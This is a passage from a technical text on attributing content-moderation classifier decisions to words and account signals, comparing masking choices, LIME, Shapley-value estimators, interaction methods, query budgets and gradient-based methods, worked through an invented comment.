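Classifiers process tokens, which may be only parts of the words people ask about. If the tokenizer splits "vermin" into "ver" and "min", masking one piece leaves a fragment that hardly any real comment contains. It is usually better to treat the word as the feature and mask all its pieces at once. This also takes fewer queries. *The Query Channel* (2026) points out that finer units increase the number of combinations that a fixed number of queries has to cover. Splitting each of the three words in two would raise the number of versions from 8 to 64.

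Coarser units also hide information. If the analyst merges "migrants vermin" into one feature, its leave-one-out effect is 0.75, but the report no longer shows the interaction between the two words. That may suit the user, who wants to know which part of the comment was the problem, but it doesn't help an auditor who suspects that the name of the group is the cause. All copies of a repeated word, however, should form a single feature. If an insult appears twice, masking one copy may change nothing because the other remains.

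According to *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023), analysts group an image's pixels into regions partly because removing one pixel rarely changes the output. Software usually draws these regions, a step called segmentation. LIME hides regions in many combinations and fits a simple weighted model to the resulting scores. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) tried several segmentation methods and found that the areas LIME marked as relevant varied strongly with the segmentation. Some segmentations came closer than others to the areas that people had marked, which makes the explanations plausible but doesn't show that they are faithful.

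*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) studies the same step in images of documents, where the segmentation defines the regions that can receive credit. Memes pose a similar problem when one region covers both a caption and part of the face beneath it, because an analyst cannot tell which of them raised the score. For a single disputed post, the analyst can draw the regions by hand around the caption, the face and any symbol.

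Account signals can be used as features as they are, but grouping them can be sensible. In Meta's example of an account takeover, the steps were suspicious only together, so an analyst could treat them as one feature before examining each step separately.

### Masking a word or replacing it

Every score in the table except that of the complete comment depends on the mask token. If the analyst instead replaces "migrants" with a neutral noun and submits "Calling people vermin is wrong," the comment scores 0.74. The effect of "migrants" falls from 0.45 to 0.06, and the platform still removes the comment. The word is therefore necessary for removal when compared with a mask, but not when compared with "people".

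These results are compatible because the two replacements test different things. The mask shows how the classifier responds with no usable word in that position, while the neutral noun shows how it would have responded if the user had made the same point about people in general. An auditor who suspects that the classifier penalises comments about migrants needs the neutral noun, and 0.06 is weak evidence for that suspicion. The mask is a closer fit for an engineer who wants to know whether the classifier's response to the insult depends on its having a target.

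Even then, the 0.35 could mean that the classifier responds to "vermin" mainly when a human target is present, or that the mask token itself lowers scores. The analyst could test this by scoring "Calling rats vermin is wrong." A low score would support the first explanation, while a score near 0.74 would suggest the second.

### Why masked text is unfamiliar to the classifier

Many moderation classifiers are built on BERT, which is first trained to predict masked words, so the mask token appears often in its training data. The classifier's developers then fine-tune it on labelled comments, which contain no masks, so this second stage doesn't train it to assign a toxicity score to a comment with masked words.

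Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) describe an extreme case in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. BERT is trained to label single words as positive or negative, and each prediction is explained by masking the word. Every explanation then compares the word's score with the score of a lone mask token, which never occurred in the labelled data. The mask token's score depends largely on the random starting weights and the training settings. Hase and colleagues accept that replacing the word changed the output, but they object that people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from its data, and this one partly reflects chance.

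Real classifiers show the effect in milder forms. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, tested the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun," which a model rated positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token, which normally fills unused space, lowered this to 0.890, as if the comma had contributed 0.089. In images, the distortion can reverse a prediction. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant regions while leaving the tumour visible changes the label to "healthy". If masking any word lowers a moderation classifier's score, every word in a removed post will seem to have contributed to the removal.

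Deleting the word avoids the mask but can change the meaning. Without "migrants", the invented comment becomes "Calling vermin is wrong," a grammatical sentence about something else. However, deletion works with any text service. A mask token works only if the analyst knows which one the model uses and the service accepts it as a token. Otherwise, the classifier receives odd punctuation.

Papers disagree on whether masks and other blanks are suitable replacements for words in the input to language models that generate text from left to right. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words with a mask token and maintains that this avoids unnatural inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that such models never learned to treat two other common blanks, padding tokens and embeddings set to zero, as an absence of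 information. The same reasoning seems to apply to a mask token that a model rarely or never met in training. The second paper's own model is an exception because it was trained to fill in masks.

Fluent infilling uses a second model to write something plausible in the gap. Kim and colleagues average the classifier's output over the likely words w:

score without word i = Σ P(w | rest of the text) × f(text with w in position i)

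Across 500 explanations, words that people had tagged as neutral got an average attribution of 0.053 log-odds when a second model filled the gaps, compared with 0.175 with padding. This method needs a query for every candidate word, and the second model may put back what the analyst removed. Balkır and colleagues note that BERT guesses a masked word correctly about half the time, which makes predictable words look unimportant. In the gap before "vermin", for example, it might well suggest "immigrants" or "refugees".

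If an analyst keeps the word "Muslims" and has a model rewrite the rest of a comment, a model trained on all comments might write something hateful around the word. The classifier would be right to flag the result, but the analyst would wrongly attribute the flag to "Muslims". To address this, Balkır and colleagues trained their infilling model only on comments labelled neutral. Their fills were of mixed quality (one variant of "I hate [women]" was "This is a subreddit I hate"), but anyone can read the variants and judge whether the comparison was fair.

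Hase and colleagues compared five kinds of replacement by removing random tokens from test sentences and recording how far accuracy fell. Mask tokens did well, as did blocking the model's attention to the removed tokens, which requires access to its internals. Deletion was up to 4.72 points worse than the best method, zeroed embeddings up to 10.45, and averaging over BERT's suggested replacements often more than 10. However, accuracy is a doubtful measure of how natural BERT's replacements are. A fluent replacement can introduce a word with the opposite meaning, and the classifier's answer is then counted as an error even though the sentence has really changed. For a disputed post, it is probably best to use both a mask, if the system accepts one, and several fluent replacements. If a word proves necessary to the decision under all of them, the evidence that it mattered is much stronger than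 if the result depends on the mask.

Most remedies for unfamiliar masks are available only to the platform. Hase and colleagues added masked examples to the training data, which improved accuracy on masked text by up to 22.9 points and lowered it by 0.7 points on ordinary text. The platform has to do this before deployment, because explaining a retrained model does not explain the model that removed the post. For images, *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends vision transformers, which split a picture into patches and can process it with some patches left out.

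Sridhar and colleagues' correction needs only the model's outputs. It learns to scale and shift the model's log-odds for masked inputs so that the predictions match those for the complete inputs as closely as possible. They tested it on medical images, exam questions and tables. For a classifier with a single score, a correction like this could move a masked comment across the threshold, but it would normally still rank "vermin" above "migrants". It is also fitted to match the original prediction even when the masked word was decisive, so it could understate that word's effect.

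### Marginal and conditional removal

Account signals have no mask token. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that the meaning of zero, one possible substitute, can be arbitrary. An account age of zero days means a brand-new account rather than an unknown age, and it may be the most suspicious value.

Analysts therefore often draw replacement values from other accounts. Marginal removal draws them from all accounts, while conditional removal draws them only from accounts that match the disputed account on the signals left in place. The two methods can disagree about whether a signal mattered at all. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows this with a function that ignores one of its two inputs.

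A moderation version of the example might involve a platform where half the accounts are new, no new account has a profile picture and every older one does. The classifier returns 1 for a new account and 0 for an old one, and the picture doesn't affect its output. A new account scores 1 against an average of 0.5, so the difference of 0.5 must be divided between the two features. With marginal removal, the account's age gets 0.5 and the missing picture gets 0. With conditional removal, each gets 0.25. The missing picture gets credit because every account without one is new, so fixing that feature alone raises the expected score to 1.

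Janzing and colleagues conclude that marginal removal is right, because the question is what happens to the program's output when someone changes its input. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same problem in a model of diabetes progression. The model ignored seven of its ten features, but conditional removal gave those seven non-zero attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that an auditor could wrongly conclude that a model uses a trait it was required to ignore.

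Covert and colleagues defend conditional removal as the only approach consistent with the rules of probability, and value it for measuring the information each feature carries. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) still calls it standard. For explaining a ban, Janzing and colleagues have the better argument, since a signal that cannot affect the output cannot have caused it. Conditional removal is useful for other purposes, such as checking whether a classifier's scores track a trait that is not among its inputs. Marginal removal, however, can create impossible accounts, such as one opened yesterday with five years of posts. Such accounts are as unlike the classifier's training data as masked text is.

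### Matching the choices to the person asking

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, advise defining the task before choosing a method. They found that once the task is defined, querying the model repeatedly can outperform more complex attributions. The right comparison input also depends on who is asking. Fernández-Loría and colleagues suggest that a bank manager may be content to compare a rejected applicant with the average, whereas the applicant needs a comparison with similar people whose applications succeeded. The table applies the same approach to moderation.

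| Who asks | Question | Output | Features | Comparison input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the comment | What change would have kept it up? | Decision, with the smallest sets that reverse it | Words or phrases | Wordings the author could have used |
| Reviewer of the appeal | Did the condemnation count for anything? | Score and decision | The quoted insult and the condemnation | The same comment with a neutral phrase in place of each |
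| Platform engineer | What does the model rely on? | Log-odds, then the decision of the whole system | Words, with separate tokens if needed | Mask tokens and several fluent fills |
| Outside auditor | Does naming this group raise the score? | Score, and decision at a stated threshold | The group's name | Other groups' names and neutral nouns |
| Owner of a disabled account | Which activity led to the ban? | Decision of the whole system | Signals, grouped where they act together | The account's own earlier values |

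## Computing attributions by querying the classifier

After choosing the features and the comparison input, an analyst with black-box access can submit altered versions of the post and record the scores. Black-box methods differ in which versions the analyst submits and how the scores are turned into an attribution. In the formulas below, v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present. For the invented comment, v is 0.05 with all three words masked and 0.80 with none masked.

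### Leave-one-out

The simplest method scores the complete post, masks one feature, scores the post again, restores the feature and moves on to the next:

attribution of i = v(all features) − v(all features except i)

For the invented comment, this gives 0.45 for "migrants", 0.65 for "vermin" and −0.10 for "wrong". A post with n features needs n + 1 queries. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applied the idea to neural networks for text under the name "erasure". According to the review *Sequential Interpretability* (2020), that version averaged the relative change in log-likelihood over a collection of texts, so it measured a feature's importance in general rather than for one decision.

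Leave-one-out assumes nothing about how features combine, because each attribution is the difference between two scores that the classifier returned. However, it works poorly when features are redundant. *Double Trouble* (2021) gives the example "Enormously entertaining for moviegoers of any age", which a sentiment classifier labelled positive with a confidence of 1.0. Removing any one word changed neither the label nor the confidence, so leave-one-out gives every word zero, even "entertaining". A post with three separate slurs could produce the same result. A zero therefore shows only that removing that word alone did not change the score.

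### LIME

LIME is short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it for any classifier that returns a score. The version for text has four steps:

1. Draw a random number of words to remove, then draw that many words at random and delete every copy of them.
2. Score the shortened text, and repeat this 5,000 times by default.
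3. Give each text a weight that falls as the number of deleted words rises.
4. Fit a linear formula, g = β₀ + β₁z₁ + … + βₙzₙ, where zᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if not, so that the weighted squared errors are as small as possible.

The coefficients β are the attribution. LIME assumes that a sum of separate word effects describes the classifier well enough near the original post. It returns coefficients even when this assumption is false, so Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the formula fits the sampled scores and showing the user the result.

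LIME gives substantial weight even to texts that are missing many of their words. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, give the default weight as exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/n))² / (2ν²)) for a text that has lost s of its n distinct words, with a bandwidth ν of 0.25. A post with 40 distinct words gets a weight of 0.98 after losing 4 of them and 0.50 after losing 20. Mardaoui and Garreau found no principled way to choose the bandwidth, and changing it can reverse the sign of a word's coefficient. In one of their examples, the coefficient for "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2.

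Applied to the invented comment's score table with the default bandwidth and unlimited samples, LIME gives about 0.33 for "migrants", 0.53 for "vermin" and −0.12 for "wrong". Weighting all the texts equally gives 0.26, 0.46 and −0.09. With the default bandwidth, the fitted formula predicts 0.72 for the complete comment rather than the disputed score of 0.80, because LIME doesn't require the two to match.

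Random sampling adds a further error, one of several sources of uncertainty that *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the coefficients converge as the number of samples grows, but the number their guarantee requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, which makes the guarantee useless for real posts. The method did much better in their experiments. They ran LIME 100 times with 5,000 samples on reviews of 29 and 35 distinct words, using simple models whose correct coefficients they could derive, and the results agreed closely with the theory.

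### The Shapley value, worked in full

To compute Shapley values, the analyst restores the words of the fully masked comment one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in score at each word's return. Three words have six orders, and the score table supplies all the changes:

| Order of return | migrants (A) | vermin (B) | wrong (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.15 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
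| A, C, B | 0.15 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| B, A, C | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.10 |
| B, C, A | 0.45 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| C, A, B | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| C, B, A | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.05 |

In the first row, for example, restoring "migrants" raises the score from 0.05 to 0.20, restoring "vermin" raises it to 0.90, and restoring "wrong" lowers it to 0.80. Every row adds up to 0.75, the gap between 0.80 and 0.05, so the averages do too. The general formula groups together the orders in which the same set S of features precedes feature i:

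φᵢ = Σ over S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The leave-one-out values add up to 1.00, which is 0.25 more than the gap, because leave-one-out counts each interaction twice, while the Shapley value splits it between the two words. "Migrants" alone adds 0.15 to the fully masked comment and "vermin" alone adds 0.35, but together they add 0.85, so their interaction is 0.35. "Wrong" has an interaction of −0.05 with each of the other words, which brings the total of the three interactions to 0.25, equal to the excess. Because "wrong" has no effect alone and only weakens the effects of the other two words, its value is the full sum of its interactions under leave-one-out (−0.10) and half that sum under the Shapley value (−0.05).

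The same calculation can be applied to the decision by coding removal as 1 and keeping as 0. The platform removes the comment only when "migrants" and "vermin" are both present, so whichever returns second changes the decision and gets the full 1. Each returns second in three of the six orders, so each gets an average of 0.5. "Wrong" gets 0 because it never moves a score across the threshold of 0.70. "Vermin" contributes more than "migrants" to the score, but they contribute equally to the decision because removal requires both. Leave-one-out on the decision gives "migrants" and "vermin" 1 each and "wrong" 0. These add up to 2, twice the change in the decision that is being attributed.

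### Why exact values are out of reach for longer posts

Computing exact attributions for an arbitrary classifier requires 2ⁿ scores for an n-word post, or about 1.1 trillion for 40 words. At one query a second, that would take about 35,000 years.

Someone who can read a model's weights can compute Shapley values quickly for some kinds of model, but probably not for others. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) considers the version of the Shapley value in which absent features take random values, and assumes that the features are independent. Under that assumption, computing the Shapley values is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output. For linear regression, decision trees and sums of trees, both can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the model. For logistic regression and for neural networks with sigmoid functions,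 both are #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions to problems such as splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for such counting problems, and few computer scientists expect to find one.

Logistic regression differs from linear regression only in the sigmoid at the end. Its log-odds are therefore a simple sum over the features, which an engineer can attribute exactly in moments. Attributing its score exactly is intractable in general. Working with log-odds doesn't avoid this problem for deep networks, because their log-odds are not a simple sum.

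Dependence between features makes attributions harder to compute. Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that the computation can be hard even for a model that only returns the value of one feature, if the features depend on one another in a simple way and the values filled in for absent features follow that dependence.

*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) proves that exact Shapley values are intractable for several kinds of neural network even when masking uses a single fixed token instead of random replacements, a method called Baseline SHAP. For ensembles of decision trees, the calculation is tractable if the trees' numbers add up to a score, but intractable if the trees vote and the majority decides. An engineer explaining an account ban by such an ensemble may therefore find it easier to attribute the score than the decision.

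*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) gives an algorithm for computing exact SHAP values for tensor networks, a broader family of models than earlier exact methods could handle. It also finds that layer width is the main obstacle to exact computation in neural networks whose weights and signals take only two values.

Full access to the model does not remove these computational limits. However, they concern the worst case and the growth with the number of features, so it is still possible to compute exact values for ten phrases with 1,024 queries. They also do not rule out approximation. In a 40-word post, changing the score of a single 20-word subset from 0 to 1 would change a word's Shapley value by less than one trillionth. No single subset of that kind matters much, so a well-chosen sample can stand in for the rest.

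### Estimating Shapley values from a sample

The direct approach is to draw orders at random and average each word's contribution over them. Each order of 40 words needs 39 new scores, because all orders share the fully masked post and the complete one, so 2,000 queries are enough for 51 orders and take about 33 minutes. The error depends on how much a word's contribution varies between orders. In the table above, the contributions of "migrants" have a standard deviation of 0.17. If a word in the longer post varied as much, 51 orders would leave a standard error of 0.17 / √51, or about 0.02. That is small enough to tell 0.30 from 0.50, but not to rank two words that differ by 0.01. Halving the error takes four times as many queries.

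Kernel SHAP makes better use of each score. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) showed that LIME's linear fit yields exact Shapley values if one changes the weights and uses every subset. Sarpong and Commey give the weight of a subset with s of the n features present as

weight = (n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size. The fit must also match the fully masked and complete posts exactly. In a 40-word post, all the subsets with 20 words together get about a tenth of the total weight that the subsets with one word get, so the fit depends heavily on posts that are nearly complete or nearly empty. LIME concentrates on the nearly complete ones, which explains why the two methods disagree about "wrong". *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) had already reported that the choice between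 the two sets of weights significantly changes how non-linear effects are divided among features.

In practice, Kernel SHAP fits its formula to a sample of subsets, so its estimate has bias as well as random error. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) recommends paired sampling, which adds little overhead. Whenever the sample contains a subset, the analyst also submits its complement, which masks exactly the words the first one kept. This greatly reduced the random error in experiments.

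*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) later explained why pairing works. It proved that Shapley values depend only on the differences between the scores of complementary subsets, and not on their averages, which an unpaired sample also has to estimate. When a classifier's interactions involve no more than two features at a time, paired Kernel SHAP returns exact values. A simpler method also works in that case, averaging a word's effect when it is the first to return and its effect when it is the last. For "migrants" this gives (0.15 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.30, the correct value. Doing this for every word in a 40-word post would take 82 queries, but an analyst cannot know in advance that larger interactions are absent.

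Theory describes how the number of queries needed grows with the number of words, n, but does not give a usable number. *Adalina* (2026) finds that a modified Kernel SHAP needs on the order of (n/ε²) × log(1/δ) queries to keep its error below ε with probability 1 − δ, provided the scores stay within a fixed range. Doubling the number of words therefore about doubles the number of queries, whereas with exact enumeration it squares that number. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) finds sufficient sample sizes that grow only slightly faster than n. The extra factor is smaller for LeverageSHAP, a variant of Kernel SHAP that chooses its subsets differently.

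Fumagalli and colleagues' benchmark is more informative for planning. On a text classifier with 14 features and 1,440 queries, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) was about 0.025 when sampling orders, 0.009 for LeverageSHAP and 0.006 for RegressionMSR, which first fits decision trees to the scores and then corrects for what the trees miss. Their own method, OddSHAP, had an error of 0.007 on this classifier but the best average rank over eight tasks. It fits a formula with interaction terms and keeps only the terms that can affect Shapley values. *PolySHAP* (2026) also improves on Kernel SHAP's accuracy by adding interaction terms, but Fumagalli and colleagues point out that fitting all of them quickly becomes slow. For a disputed post, the best methods may reduce the error only modestly in absolute terms, but they require no additional queries.

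### Partition-based SHAP

The SHAP software library also offers a method that arranges the words in a tree, splitting the post into two parts and then splitting each part again until only single words remain. The method divides the credit between the two largest parts first and then within each part, so it considers only orders that keep the words of a part together. With a balanced tree, the number of queries grows roughly with the square of the number of words, to about 1,600 for a 40-word post. An analyst who stops early gets credit for phrases instead of single words.

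The results are Owen values, a relative of Shapley values, and they can depend on the tree. For the invented comment, every tree gives 0.30, 0.50 and −0.05, because its words interact only in pairs and each pair splits its effect equally. But suppose a score rises by 0.60 only when three words are all present. The Shapley value of each word is 0.20. If the tree first separates one word from the other two, the Owen values are 0.30 for that word and 0.15 for each of the others. That split is reasonable if the other two words form a phrase, but arbitrary if the software happened to divide the post there. Reports of Owen values should therefore include the tree.

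### Searching for the smallest change

A user who asks what would have kept their post online needs an irreducible set of words, meaning that masking all of them reverses the decision but masking only some of them does not.

The simplest search removes each word in turn, then every pair, then every group of three, and so on until the decision changes. In *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2019) timed this search on a model that predicted a user's gender from 34 films. The prediction changed only when six films were removed, and finding them took 117 minutes with the model running locally. The search had to test as many as 1.7 million combinations, which would take over 19 days at one query a second.

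A heuristic called SEDC (originally "Search for Explanations for Document Classification") needs far fewer queries. It begins with leave-one-out and stops if any removal reverses the decision. Otherwise it keeps the removal that lowered the score most, tries removing each remaining word as well, and continues from the most promising set found so far. If it never has to backtrack, finding a set of six out of 34 features takes at most 34 + 33 + 32 + 31 + 30 + 29 = 189 queries, plus one for the original. For the invented comment, SEDC stops after the first round because masking either "migrants" or "vermin" reverses the decision. When two sets have the same size, Ramon and colleagues prefer the one that lowers the score more, so they would report "vermin". For an appeal it seems better to report both, because either word would be a correct answer.

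SEDC provably finds the smallest set when the model is linear. With other models it can go wrong when no single removal lowers the score, as in the film review above, because it has no drop in score to guide its search. Ramon and colleagues therefore tested two hybrids, LIME-C and SHAP-C, which rank the features by a LIME or SHAP attribution and remove them from the top until the decision changes. On 13 datasets SEDC was usually the fastest, but it failed to find an answer for some non-linear models. LIME-C was a good alternative with stable running times. SHAP-C had trouble when the classes were very unequal in size, as they are in moderation, where violations are a small minority of posts.

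None of the three methods guarantees that its set is irreducible. The analyst can check by restoring each word in turn and removing it from the set if the decision stays reversed. *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* (2020) shows that the same search works on images, with regions in place of words.

### Recovering interactions from few queries

An analyst can't tell from a Shapley value of 0.30 for "migrants" that much of the word's effect depends on "vermin". A classifier that started at 0.05 and added 0.30, 0.50 and −0.05 for the three words would have the same Shapley values. Detecting the interaction requires comparing four scores: 0.90 − 0.20 − 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.35. Masking every pair in a 40-word post takes 821 queries, including the original and the single removals. Masking every group of up to five words takes about 760,000.

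SPEX, the Spectral Explainer of Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoids this enumeration by assuming that only a few interactions matter and that each involves few words. It rewrites the scores as a sum of Fourier coefficients, one for each set of words T:

v(S) = Σ over T of (−1)^(number of words in both S and T) × F(T)

The invented comment has eight coefficients. The coefficient for all three words together is 0, and of the three pairs, "migrants" and "vermin" has by far the largest coefficient. In a long post, almost all the coefficients are assumed to be close to zero.

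SPEX chooses its masks so that each batch of queries collects the coefficients into 256 bins. If large coefficients are rare, many bins contain just one large coefficient. Shifting the masks then reverses the sign of that coefficient in some queries, and the pattern of signs identifies the words involved. The pattern is based on an error-correcting code, so it tolerates small errors in the scores. With its published settings, SPEX needs about 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂(n) queries for n words, or roughly 20,000 for 40 words. Kang and colleagues applied it to texts of up to about 1,000 features, where it reproduced the model's outputs up to 20% more accurately than methods that ignore interactions. They warn that it can fail if the interactions are not sparse and that the number of queries may still be too high.

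ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many queries. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) noticed that when a set of features interacts strongly, its smaller subsets usually have large coefficients too. When they removed one feature from each of a model's strongest interactions, the remaining set was also among the strongest more than 80% of the time. Gradient boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, are good at learning such hierarchies. ProxySPEX scores randomly masked versions of the text, trains the trees to predict those scores, reads the Fourier coefficients from the trees and keeps at most the few hundred largest. On film reviews, questions about documents and captioned images, it matched the model's outputs about 15% to 25% better than a linear formula.

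The hierarchy assumption still holds when two words raise the score only together, because masking either one changes the score on average and so gives each word its own nonzero Fourier coefficient. The assumption is harder to satisfy when either word alone has one effect and the pair has the opposite effect. Double negatives come close to this pattern. Kang and colleagues give the example of "never fails" in a favourable review, where methods without interactions give each word a misleading attribution.

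*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) improves on ProxySPEX with a method called ProxySHAP. Like ProxySPEX, it trains trees on masked inputs, but it computes the trees' interactions exactly instead of cutting off the smaller ones. It can then estimate what the trees missed and add that as a correction. On 54 datasets, it had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, an extension of Kernel SHAP to interactions. The correction's random error grows quickly with the number of features and the size of the interactions, so Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly below 30 features. For medium-sized problems above that, it helped with interactions only with more than 10,000 queries, so the trees alone are probably better for a 40-word post on a slow service.

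These results call for caution in a dispute about a single removal, because SPEX and ProxySPEX measure accuracy on randomly masked texts, which lose about half their words. Only one in 3,000 such versions of a 40-word post would keep more than three quarters of it. A surrogate can therefore be very accurate on average and still be wrong about the texts closest to the original post. Before relying on a reported interaction between two words, the analyst should test it with four queries that mask neither word, only the first, only the second, and both, with the rest of the post intact.

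### Query budgets for a 40-word post

At one query a second, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 41 | 41 seconds |
| SEDC, three words removed without backtracking | 118 | 2 minutes |
| Every single word and every pair masked | 821 | 14 minutes |
| ProxySPEX, largest budget in its published tests | about 1,700 | 28 minutes |
| Kernel SHAP with 2,000 samples | 2,000 | 33 minutes |
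| LIME with default settings | 5,000 | 83 minutes |
| SPEX with published settings | about 20,000 | nearly 6 hours |
| Complete search for sets of up to six words | 4.6 million | 53 days |
| Exact Shapley values | 1.1 trillion | 35,000 years |

An engineer who can score 1,000 texts a second on the platform's own machines could run every method down to SPEX in under half a minute, but exact Shapley values would still take 35 years. Sampling methods gain the most from parallel computing because their masks can all be chosen in advance, whereas each round of SEDC depends on the results of the previous one. For most single disputes, it seems sensible to start with leave-one-out, mask all the pairs if the budget allows, and use sampling only if those results leave the score unexplained. Merging words into phrases often saves more queries than using a better estimator.

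### When the service returns only a label

Some services return only "allowed" or "violating", without a score. A customer who can set the threshold can still recover the score. Submitting the same text at a threshold of 0.5, then at 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the reply, and so on, determines the score to within 0.001 after ten queries.

An analyst who cannot adjust the threshold can still attribute the decision itself. *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (2020) computes attribution scores for a loan classifier that returns only 0 or 1, using only those outputs and a description of typical applicants. Leave-one-out also works on labels, but it misses redundant insults because removing one of them leaves the label unchanged. With only labels, SEDC cannot tell which removal came closest to reversing the decision, so it has nothing to guide its search.

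Ribeiro and colleagues allow LIME to use a yes-or-no answer instead of a score, but a linear formula fits such answers poorly. For the invented comment, LIME with default settings would give "migrants" and "vermin" weights of about 0.59 each and "wrong" a weight of −0.17, although masking "wrong" never changes the decision.

Shapley values for the decision are a better fit, and using labels reduces the number of queries needed for each random order of the words. As the analyst restores the words of a removed post in a random order, the decision has to change from "keep" to "remove" at some point. Testing the halfway point shows which half contains a change, so repeated halving finds the word responsible among 40 positions in at most six queries. With 2,000 queries, the analyst can examine 333 orders instead of 51. The share of orders in which a word changes the decision to "remove" estimates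 its Shapley value, with a standard error of about 0.03 if the true share is 0.5. This shortcut assumes that the decision changes only once in each order. If a post is close to the threshold, words that lower its score, such as "wrong", can make the decision change more than once, so it is worth checking a few orders in full.

A simpler measure is the share of altered posts that the service still flags. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) uses a share of this kind, called the stability rate, to measure how well a prediction withstands changes up to a given size. An analyst could mask five random words in each version of a post, then compare how often the service flags versions with and without a suspected word. With a hundred versions of each kind, the analyst could reliably detect a difference of about 20 percentage points, but not one of 5.

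A related problem is that language models behind closed interfaces may return text without probabilities. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts LIME to this case by removing whole sentences and measuring how much the generated answer worsens. Using sentences also keeps the number of features small.

### When only the removal is visible

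Someone whose post was removed can usually experiment only by posting altered versions on the platform, so they can't use methods that need hundreds of queries. They are limited to testing one suspicion chosen in advance, for instance that the platform removes a statement when it contains "vermin" and leaves it up when it contains a neutral word instead.

Even that has to be repeated, because reviewers, user reports and changes to the system also affect removals. The platform might remove all five posts with the word and none of five matching posts without it. Chance alone would produce that split only once in 252 times, or once in 20 with three posts of each kind. The posts should go up in random order, since a rule change halfway through could otherwise look like an effect of the word.

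The posts can also affect the decisions made about one another. A removal may count against the account and make further removals more likely, and a copy of a removed image may match an entry in a hash bank without reaching any classifier. Spreading the posts over several accounts reduces the effect of earlier removals on an account, but it may break the platform's rules, and the systems under study may flag it as coordinated abuse. Repeating an insult in public can also hurt people, even in a sentence that condemns it.

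An analyst can instead run leave-one-out or SEDC on an open classifier such as Detoxify. This is free and may suggest which word triggered the moderation decision. But the attribution applies only to Detoxify, even if the deployed classifier gives the original post the same label.

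## Computing attributions from the model's internals

A platform engineer, or an auditor with full access, can work directly with the deployed classifier's weights instead of a stand-in such as Detoxify. They can trace the calculation backwards from the score to the words. They can also change values inside the network and record how the score changes, which no outsider can do.

### The plain gradient and gradient times input

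The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number in the input. Each slope is the rate at which the score changes as that number changes. Software computes all the slopes together by backpropagation, which is also used to train the network. This takes about as much computation as a few queries, however long the post is.

Gradient times input multiplies each feature's slope by the feature's value, or by the difference between that value and its value in the comparison input. This gives each feature's exact contribution in a linear model, but only an estimate in a neural network, because it assumes the slope stays the same all the way to the comparison input.

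*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows how that assumption fails with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. Suppose x is the number of insults in a comment, so one insult is enough for the maximum score. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the gradient and gradient times input are both 0, even though the score would be 0 without the insults.

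The sigmoid's compression of scores near 1 also shrinks gradients. Its slope is score × (1 − score), which is 0.25 at a score of 0.50 but only about 0.01 at 0.99, so the clearest violations tend to have very small gradients. Taking the gradient of the log-odds instead avoids this, but it doesn't correct any flattening in earlier layers.

The decision is even harder to attribute with gradients, because it changes only at the threshold. Its gradient is undefined there and 0 everywhere else. The same is true of a hard cutoff between stages of a cascade. An engineer can use gradients to explain one stage's score, but has to mask words and rerun the whole system to find out which changes would have reversed a removal.

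### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients avoids the flat region by averaging the slope over the whole straight path from the comparison input x′ to the real input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

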